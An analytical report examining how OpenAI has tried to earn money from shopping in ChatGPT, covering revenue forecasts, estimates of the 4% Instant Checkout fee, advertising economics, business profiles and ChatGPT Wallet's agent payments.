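In spring 2025, OpenAI forecast that "free user monetization", meaning income from people who don't subscribe, would bring in $1 billion in 2026 and nearly $25 billion in 2029, according to MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads*. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029* reported that executives had considered both ads and affiliate fees.

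The forecast had grown by September. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, says OpenAI expected about $110 billion from free users between 2026 and 2030, through shopping commissions or possibly advertising. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030* says OpenAI was forecasting in November that new shopping and advertising products would bring in about 20% of its revenue.

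OpenAI was still pitching shopping as part of its business when the fee took effect. On 18 January 2026, its chief financial officer described the free version of ChatGPT as "ad- and commerce-supported" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). In February, The Information wrote that OpenAI had promoted shopping in ChatGPT as a major business opportunity while trying to raise tens of billions of dollars.

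These forecasts are weak evidence of what the fee could have earned. OpenAI made them while seeking money from investors, and made most of them before it had sold anything through ChatGPT. The Information, which broke many of the stories, later asked how anyone could take revenue forecasts as far out as 2030 seriously. It also quoted the analyst Jim Chanos, a well-known skeptic, who had suggested that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses".

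### Working out the fee income

An outside estimate needs four numbers:

revenue = product queries × conversion rate × average order × take rate

Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's Instant Checkout is an Instant Threat* supplies the first three. It started with the 18 billion messages people were sending ChatGPT each week and took 2.1% of them, the share of conversations that OpenAI's research had found involved products someone could buy. That gives 378 million messages. At about five messages per conversation, that makes 75.6 million shopping conversations a week, or 3.9 billion a year. Marketplace Pulse calls these conversations "queries".

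It then assumed that 2% of the conversations would end in a purchase averaging $70. That gives 78 million orders and about $5.5 billion of gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of the goods sold. OpenAI's 4% fee would be $218 million.

The result is the product of the four numbers, so halving any one of them halves it. The table holds the 3.9 billion conversations and the $70 order fixed and varies the other two. The take rates are Altman's 2%, the actual 4% and Amazon's typical 15%.

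| Conversations ending in a purchase | GMV | At 2% | At 4% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.5 billion | $11 million | $22 million | $82 million |
| 0.67% | $1.8 billion | $36 million | $73 million | $273 million |
| 2% | $5.5 billion | $109 million | $218 million | $819 million |
| 5% | $13.7 billion | $273 million | $546 million | $2.0 billion |

The 5% row is the "highly optimistic" case from Marketplace Pulse, which published a slightly higher GMV of $14.7 billion. The 0.67% row uses a third of the 2% figure, the reduction Walmart's result would suggest if the 2% described purchases made through links.

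#### The weakest number

The conversion rate is the least certain of the four inputs. Marketplace Pulse presents its 2% as a modest assumption, and the highest plausible value is 25 times the lowest.

The best available data are on people who clicked from ChatGPT to a store. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* covers 973 online stores around the world. Between February and August 2025, 4.15 million visits from ChatGPT led to 44,437 orders at these stores, so about 1.1% of visits ended in a purchase. The average order was $137, nearly twice what Marketplace Pulse assumed. The average visit therefore brought in about $1.47 in sales.

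Marketplace Pulse's assumptions come to $1.40 in sales per conversation, so its total would be about right if every conversation produced one store visit. But many shopping conversations never lead to a visit. Someone may ask which running shoes suit flat feet, read the answer and close the app. If only one in five conversations led to a visit, about 0.2% of conversations would end in a purchase, and at $137 an order the fee would earn about $46 million a year. One in five is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published the real share.

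A "Buy" button could have done better than these links by selling to people who would never have clicked through, but Walmart's experience suggests otherwise. The study also credits each order to the last link the shopper followed, so it misses people who found a product in ChatGPT and bought it later by another route, though those sales wouldn't have earned OpenAI a fee either.

Sales per visit from ChatGPT grew by about a third, though, between the study's first six months and its last three. The share of visits that ended in a purchase rose from about 0.8% to 1.1%, which more than offset a fall in the average order from $152 to $136.

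#### The other three numbers

The 3.9 billion conversations are worldwide, but Instant Checkout was available only in the United States. Stackline's *ChatGPT is becoming a shopping destination* estimates that US consumers asked ChatGPT 84 million shopping questions a week. That is about 22% of the 378 million shopping messages in Marketplace Pulse's calculation, a believable share for one country. Under Marketplace Pulse's other assumptions, the US part of the fee would be about $49 million a year. It would be about $10 million if there were one store visit for every five conversations and sales per visit matched those measured in the study.

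Even the $10 million assumes that shoppers could buy every product in the chat, when OpenAI had connected only a few dozen merchants.

Marketplace Pulse based its calculation on the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had when the checkout launched. By January 2026, ChatGPT had nearly 900 million. If shopping conversations grew at the same rate, the worldwide estimate would rise from $218 million to about $281 million.

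The take rate is the only one of the four that OpenAI set itself. A higher fee would probably have reduced sales, which the table holds constant, so the last column likely overstates what OpenAI could have earned by charging as much as Amazon.

Before the 4% rate was public, Cowen argued to Altman that a traveler could use the smartest model to find a hotel and then book it through a cheaper, less capable service, so OpenAI could charge only about as much as that service did. ChatGPT's shoppers already had such an alternative, the free link to the merchant's website. At a 15% fee, a merchant would have had much more reason to leave the checkout off and rely on the link.

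Altman answered that margins on most goods and services would fall dramatically, and that companies like OpenAI would make more money at a lower margin. That requires sales to grow faster than the margin shrinks. Earning $1 billion a year in fees takes $25 billion in sales at 4% and $50 billion at 2%.

### How much would it have mattered to OpenAI?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October 2026, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had said, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Annualized revenue scales recent revenue up to a full year, so OpenAI had not necessarily earned $50 billion over the previous twelve months. At a rate of $50 billion a year,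 OpenAI takes in $218 million in a little over a day and a half.

OpenAI's revenue was smaller in January, when Friar put the annualized figure for 2025 at more than $20 billion, so the fee would have been a larger share of it. But $218 million is still only about 1% of that figure. It is also about 1% of the $17 billion in cash that OpenAI expected to use up in 2026, according to the September forecast.

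OpenAI could have earned much more from a 4% fee only if ChatGPT had become one of the world's largest marketplaces. The table compares the sales ChatGPT would have needed with the $575 billion in annual sales that Marketplace Pulse estimates for Amazon's independent sellers.

| Yearly income for OpenAI | Sales needed at 4% | Compared with Amazon's independent sellers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the spring 2025 forecast for free users in 2026 | $25 billion | 4% |
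| $3 billion, to match an advertising business of that size | $75 billion | 13% |
| $25 billion, roughly the spring 2025 forecast for free users in 2029 | $625 billion | 109% |

The $3 billion is a little more than the $2.5 billion in advertising revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026).

Marketplace Pulse's estimate works out to 31 cents a year for each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, well below the $2 per free user that OpenAI had originally projected for 2026 and the $15 it had projected for 2030. At 4%, each free user would have had to spend $50 a year through ChatGPT to bring in $2, and $375 to bring in $15.

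Commissions at this rate could therefore have supplied only a small part of the revenue OpenAI forecast from free users, and most of the rest would have had to come from advertising. When the checkout launched, Forrester expected commissions to let OpenAI put off selling ads (*Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout*). But OpenAI announced its advertising test on 16 January 2026, ten days before Shopify merchants began paying the 4%.

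### What would OpenAI have had left?

Because the fee was refundable, returns would have reduced the income first. If buyers had returned a fifth of their orders by value, the income would have fallen from $218 million to $175 million.

Merchants and their payment companies bore most of the direct costs of each sale, including fraud checks and disputed payments. OpenAI still had to keep out fraudulent sellers and stop people from breaking into ChatGPT accounts and ordering with someone else's saved card.

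Support could have been expensive relative to the fee. OpenAI earned $2.80 on a $70 order, so spending $10 of staff time on one confused shopper would use up the fees from nearly four orders. Tax compliance cost OpenAI little at first, but would have cost more if it had expanded to more big brands. OpenAI hasn't published figures for any of these costs.

Running the model was probably the largest cost, because OpenAI paid for every conversation but earned a fee only on those that ended in a purchase. At a 2% conversion rate, the $2.80 fee from one order would have to cover 50 conversations, which allows 5.6 cents for each. At 0.67% it would have to cover 150, at 1.9 cents each, and at 0.2% it would have to cover 500, at about half a cent each.

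Friar wrote that OpenAI could run its models for "cents per million tokens" (a token is a short piece of text). If that means less than $1 per million, a shopping conversation that used 20,000 tokens would cost less than 2 cents. The fee would easily cover that at a 2% conversion rate and barely cover it at 0.67%, but might not at 0.2%.

OpenAI was already paying to answer shopping questions, without earning a commission, before the checkout existed. In deciding whether to offer the checkout, it only needed to count the costs the checkout added, so the fee could have been worth collecting even if few shopping conversations led to a purchase. The full cost of those conversations matters for judging whether commissions could pay for free shopping advice.

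OpenAI forecast a gross margin of 80–85% on free users, according to The Decoder. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, but before research and most salaries. At that margin, OpenAI would keep about $175–186 million of the $218 million. But the forecast covered advertising as well as commissions, and OpenAI made it when the business barely existed.

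Neither OpenAI nor Shopify has disclosed how much OpenAI collected. The amount from Shopify merchants was probably tiny. If 30 of them had each sold $50,000 in goods through ChatGPT while the fee applied, OpenAI would have received $60,000, less refunds and any free trials. It may have earned more from Walmart and from Etsy's sellers, but their rates are not public.

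## How has OpenAI tried to earn money from shopping since?

OpenAI has earned money from shopping mainly by selling advertising. Since it withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026, merchants have paid nothing to appear in ChatGPT's answers. For now, OpenAI also takes no cut of purchases its AI agents make with ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service it launched in November. Just after Cyber Monday, its advertising revenue was running at an annual rate of about $3 billion. That is nearly 14 times the $218 million that the 4% fee could have earned under Marketplace Pulse's assumptions, although some of the advertising revenue probably comes from businesses that don't sell goods.

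| Arrangement | What the merchant does | Where the shopper pays | What OpenAI receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free listing | Shares its product data | Merchant's website | Nothing |
| ChatGPT app | Builds its own service inside ChatGPT | Usually the merchant's website | Apparently nothing |
| Advertising | Sets a budget and bids for space | Merchant's website | A payment per view or click |
| Business profile | Claims a listing and keeps it up to date | Not part of the service | No reported charge |
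| ChatGPT Wallet | Lets OpenAI's agents use its website | Merchant's website, through the agent | No share of the sale for now |

### Free links and apps

A shopper who asks ChatGPT for running shoes still gets a selection of products. The shopper now pays on the merchant's website, and the merchant owes OpenAI nothing. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) reports that Shopify still lists eligible products by default, and did so when Meta's shopping service opened.

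OpenAI pays to run the model that answers the question even when it charges nothing for the link. It gets that money back only if the person subscribes or sees an ad.

A ChatGPT app takes more work because the retailer has to build its own service. Even then, the shopper usually still pays on the retailer's website.

OpenAI doesn't appear to take a share of sales made through apps. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) described advertising as one pillar of the company's business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and charges to developers who use its models, but did not list commissions on sales. OpenAI could have private agreements with particular retailers, but it would probably have mentioned commissions if they brought in much money.

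Apps could move advertising income from OpenAI to the retailer. For example, brands could pay Walmart for a better position in the results that its assistant, Sparky, shows inside ChatGPT. OpenAI would benefit only indirectly, because a useful app gives people another reason to open ChatGPT.

### How merchants buy ads

Merchants can buy ads themselves through Ads Manager, OpenAI's online tool for advertisers. OpenAI sold ads only in the United States in April, but by 24 September it listed 63 countries, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). Tens of thousands of advertisers were using the service by the end of August.

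OpenAI chooses which ad to show through an auction. Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* how a language model first works out what the person wants from several messages in the conversation. Suppose a shopper asks for running shoes, mentions having flat feet, and then asks what would suit a marathon. The last message doesn't mention shoes or flat feet, but OpenAI could infer from the whole conversation that an ad for supportive running shoes might be relevant. If the shopper clicks on the ad, any purchase takes place on the merchant's website.

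In September 2026, OpenAI made it easier for Shopify merchants to advertise in ChatGPT by releasing an app called ChatGPT Ads in Shopify's App Store. *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Nichols, 2026) reports that merchants can install the app free, connect their store to ChatGPT, set a budget and choose products to promote. ChatGPT then shows those products in ads marked as such. The app was available only to US merchants at first, but OpenAI said it would release it on 23 September in other countries where it sells ads.

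Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, called Shopify OpenAI's first commerce partner. That must refer to advertising, because Etsy was the first partner for Instant Checkout.

The advertising app avoids the retailer-by-retailer setup that delayed the checkout. An advertiser only has to supply product data and a budget, because its own website already handles the order, payment and tax.

OpenAI also introduced sponsored agents that month. Clicking on certain ads opens a conversation with an agent that the advertiser pays for. For example, a shoe brand's agent could help a runner choose between two of the brand's shoes. The agent gives the shopper more information than a normal ad does, but the advertiser has an interest in the sale.

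### Who pays if nobody buys?

Merchants paid OpenAI the 4% fee only after making a sale, but they pay for advertising even if nobody buys.

By June 2026, the price of 1,000 ad views in ChatGPT had fallen from $60 to $25 within weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*. The table compares the $25 a merchant would pay for 1,000 views with the 4% fee it would have paid on orders of $70 each.

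| Orders from 1,000 views | Cost of the ads | Cost at 4% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.00 | $0.00 |
| 1 | $25.00 | $2.80 |
| 5 | $25.00 | $14.00 |
| 9 | $25.00 | $25.20 |
| 20 | $25.00 | $56.00 |

Advertising costs the merchant less than the fee only if at least 9 in every 1,000 views lead to an order, but it can still be worth buying with far fewer. A merchant with a 30% margin earns $21 on a $70 order, so two orders cover the $25 cost of 1,000 views, provided the merchant wouldn't have received them without the ads. At the earlier price of $60, it would have needed three.

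Advertisers can also pay per click, which splits the risk between them and OpenAI. OpenAI earns nothing if people ignore the ad, and the advertiser loses money if people click but don't buy.

The study of 973 online stores that measured visits from ChatGPT's ordinary links gives an idea of what a click might be worth. The average visit brought in $1.47 in sales, so a 4% commission would have come to about 6 cents per visit. A merchant with a 30% margin could have paid up to 44 cents per visit before losing money, again assuming that it wouldn't have made the sales otherwise. OpenAI can therefore charge much more for a click than it could have earned from a 4% commission and still leave the merchant a profit.

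The same figures suggest that paying $25 for 1,000 views would often be a poor deal. At 44 cents of profit per visit, a merchant would need about 57 clicks per 1,000 views to break even. The estimate leaves out repeat purchases. People who click on ads may also buy more or less often than those who follow ordinary links.

Several days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion milestone in August, advertising agencies wrote on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). These complaints don't show how ads performed on average, but they do show why OpenAI's advertising revenue is weak evidence that ChatGPT sells products. OpenAI earns the same amount from an ad view whether or not the person buys, at least until disappointed advertisers stop paying.

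Returns are also riskier for an advertiser. Unlike the refundable 4% fee, a payment for a view or a click is owed even if the customer returns the order, so the merchant loses both the sale and the money it spent to find the customer.

Advertising does give merchants more control over their spending. A store can set a $200 budget, check the results and stop. It can also advertise only its most profitable products.

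Some clicks may come from shoppers who would otherwise have followed ChatGPT's free link to the same store, and those cost the merchant money without adding a sale.

### How much does advertising earn?

OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue grew from $100 million in March 2026 to $1 billion at the end of August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that it had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November).

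Friar's figures are less certain than the August one, which OpenAI published itself. They come from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which identifies the occasion only as an AI industry event. They are consistent with the earlier growth, but it's unclear how many days of sales Friar used to calculate the $3 billion.

The length of that period matters because stores advertise heavily around Cyber Monday. At $3 billion a year, OpenAI earns about $58 million a week from ads, compared with about $38 million at $2 billion. If the higher rate lasted only a week, the holiday peak added about $19 million, not $1 billion. The $2 billion rate is therefore a safer guide to the size of the business, although continued growth could raise the rate above $3 billion even without holiday advertising.

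OpenAI will very probably miss its $2.5 billion advertising forecast for 2026, which it made in April, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. If revenue grew steadily between the published figures and stayed at the $3 billion annual rate until the end of December, OpenAI would earn roughly $0.9 billion for the year, because the rate was far lower in earlier months.

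Even so, $0.9 billion would be about four times the estimated $218 million that the 4% fee would bring in over a year. It would be less than 3% of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026, according to EconoTimes.

Lower prices probably helped OpenAI attract advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes the price cuts as part of a wider push that included new tools for advertisers and staff hired from Meta. But OpenAI has to show more ads at lower prices to earn the same revenue. At $25 per 1,000 views, earning $3 billion a year would take 120 billion views, or about two a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI also sells ads by the click and may have changed its prices since June. OpenAI could show many more than two ads a week if users will tolerate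 them and advertisers want them.

### Business profiles and Business Agents

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI introduced standalone tools that let businesses manage how they appear in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026), which draws on a Gulf News report, describes a trial version of Business Hub, where a company can claim an existing listing or create a profile. After OpenAI verifies it, the company can update its product catalog, prices and stock.

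This could fix one weakness of Instant Checkout, which sometimes showed shoppers sold-out products. A store that runs out of a size 10 shoe can now correct its own listing, although it has to keep the listing up to date. The service may be most useful to businesses that don't use Shopify, since Shopify already sends its merchants' product data to ChatGPT.

Business Agents, a separate feature, answer customers' questions about a company's goods and services, such as whether a particular shoe runs small. At launch, OpenAI offered them only to eligible online stores and online service companies in the United States, though businesses could create profiles wherever ChatGPT and the profile service were available. OpenAI said it would extend the tools to more regions and types of business but gave no dates.

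EconoTimes mentions no charge for either one. If they are free, OpenAI could still earn money from them indirectly, because a company that has uploaded its catalog and set up an agent has already done much of the work needed to advertise. When OpenAI announced its advertising milestone in August, it also said it was exploring new ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER.

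A Business Agent also differs from a sponsored agent in how shoppers reach it. Shoppers open a sponsored agent by clicking on an ad that the advertiser has paid for. OpenAI hasn't said that a Business Agent requires an ad.

### How does ChatGPT Wallet work?

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet. Wallet gives OpenAI's personal AI agents, called "dots", a way to pay. Dots can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user, and this time they shop on the merchant's own website.

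Suppose a user asks a dot to buy running shoes for less than $100. The dot finds a pair and prepares the order on the store's website. Before the dot can pay, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved.

The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the dot uses to pay the store. Neither the dot nor the store sees the user's real card number, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*. OpenAI built the service with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Users keep their card's rewards and its protection against problems such as defective shoes. The store still sets the price and handles delivery, returns and customer service.

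At launch, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's expensive consumer plan, could use Wallet, and they had to be at least 18 and have an eligible US card. OpenAI said it wanted to start small and learn from real purchases.

| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | ChatGPT users in the United States | US Pro subscribers using dots |
| What the merchant needed | A connection to ChatGPT, directly or through a platform such as Shopify | A website that lets agents in and accepts their payments |
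| Where the order took place | In the chat | On the merchant's website |
| Who approved the purchase | The shopper | The shopper |
| OpenAI's share of the sale | 4% from Shopify merchants | None for now |

The main advantage over Instant Checkout is that merchants don't have to build a new checkout. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says businesses can accept these payments "with their existing systems". A dot can in principle buy from any store whose website allows it access, while Instant Checkout worked only with stores that OpenAI had connected.

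It could also solve several of the problems that led shoppers to give up on Instant Checkout. A dot using the store's website can put shoes and socks in the same cart, and it may be able to apply a coupon or use the customer's loyalty account. How reliably it does this depends on the agent and the website, and OpenAI has published no results.

OpenAI currently earns no commission on these purchases, CNBC reported. Chaya Nayak, who leads product for monetization and payments at OpenAI, told CNBC that the company's goal was to focus on merchants and card networks and build something "safe and easy to use". 杨 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews in *OpenAI 推出支付功能 ChatGPT Wallet*, thinks Wallet could become a new source of revenue. For now, Wallet can earn OpenAI money only if it leads people to take out or keep a Pro subscription.

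A store probably pays only its usual processing fee on a Wallet order, since it accepts the token as a card payment.

Charging merchants later would be harder than it was with Instant Checkout. Shopify could collect the 4% because its merchants had agreed to its terms. A store that receives an order from a dot may have no agreement with OpenAI, so OpenAI would have to persuade the store to sign one or charge the cardholder, the bank or the card network instead.

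OpenAI expects people to eventually let agents buy things without approving each order. Shoppers would set limits in advance, such as $50 a month on household goods. This would save them more effort than Instant Checkout did, because they wouldn't need to be present for each purchase. It would also give OpenAI's software much more influence over which store gets the sale.

### Websites that block agents

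With Wallet, a dot can try to buy from a store that has never dealt with OpenAI, but the store can block it.

Amazon does not allow AI agents to buy on its site, according to CNBC. United Airlines said on 11 November, two days before Wallet's launch, that it would stop agents from booking tickets. Constantin reports that the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking agents.

Whatever its other concerns, Amazon has a commercial reason to do this, because an agent that goes straight to the right product may skip the ads that sellers pay for. Like Walmart, Amazon also wants to decide which products a customer sees.

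Amazon's decision limits what Wallet can do, since a large share of online shopping happens on Amazon. But the decision could help merchants who also have their own stores. If a dot can't buy a pair of shoes on Amazon, it may buy them from the brand's website, where the merchant pays much less in fees. A shopper who wants Amazon's delivery, however, may place the order without the dot.

Other websites may block agents by accident. Many stores use firewalls to keep out automated programs, which can steal data or buy up limited stock, and these firewalls can block a dot too. Even if the dot gets through, the store's fraud detection may reject the payment or cancel the order because the purchase doesn't look like a person made it.

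OpenAI has published a guide on how businesses can avoid blocking its agents. The guide also advises them to upload their product data and set up a business profile. OpenAI is working with the fraud prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe, so that their systems recognize genuine purchases. This approach reduces integration but doesn't eliminate it. Because a few such companies serve many stores, one change to their systems could help thousands of merchants.

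### Pressure for quick revenue

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo on 3 December 2026 to put short-term revenue ahead of user growth. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and Brockman wrote that investors would then look more closely at its results. The company's most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg's account of the memo.

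Under time discounting, revenue is worth more the sooner it arrives. If OpenAI discounted future revenue by a third for each year of waiting, $100 million expected in six months would count as about $82 million, and $100 million expected in two years as about $44 million. The one-third rate is hypothetical, but Brockman did tell staff to plan around six months rather than two years.

The Wall Street Journal reported on the same day that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at an annualized $50 billion, nearly 20%, or about $12 billion, below its target. That gap is four times what advertising would earn in a year at its Cyber Monday rate. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026 and was struggling to raise another $20 billion from investors.

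The reasoning in Brockman's memo favors advertising over Wallet, at least on their current terms. Brockman criticized measures such as weekly users because they "require a second step to turn into revenue". The number of Wallet purchases has the same drawback as long as OpenAI takes no cut, while a merchant who buys an ad pays OpenAI straight away. OpenAI will still make some long-term investments, such as developing drugs with AI, and could decide to treat Wallet as one. But the memo gives the people who run Wallet a stronger reason to find a way to charge for it.
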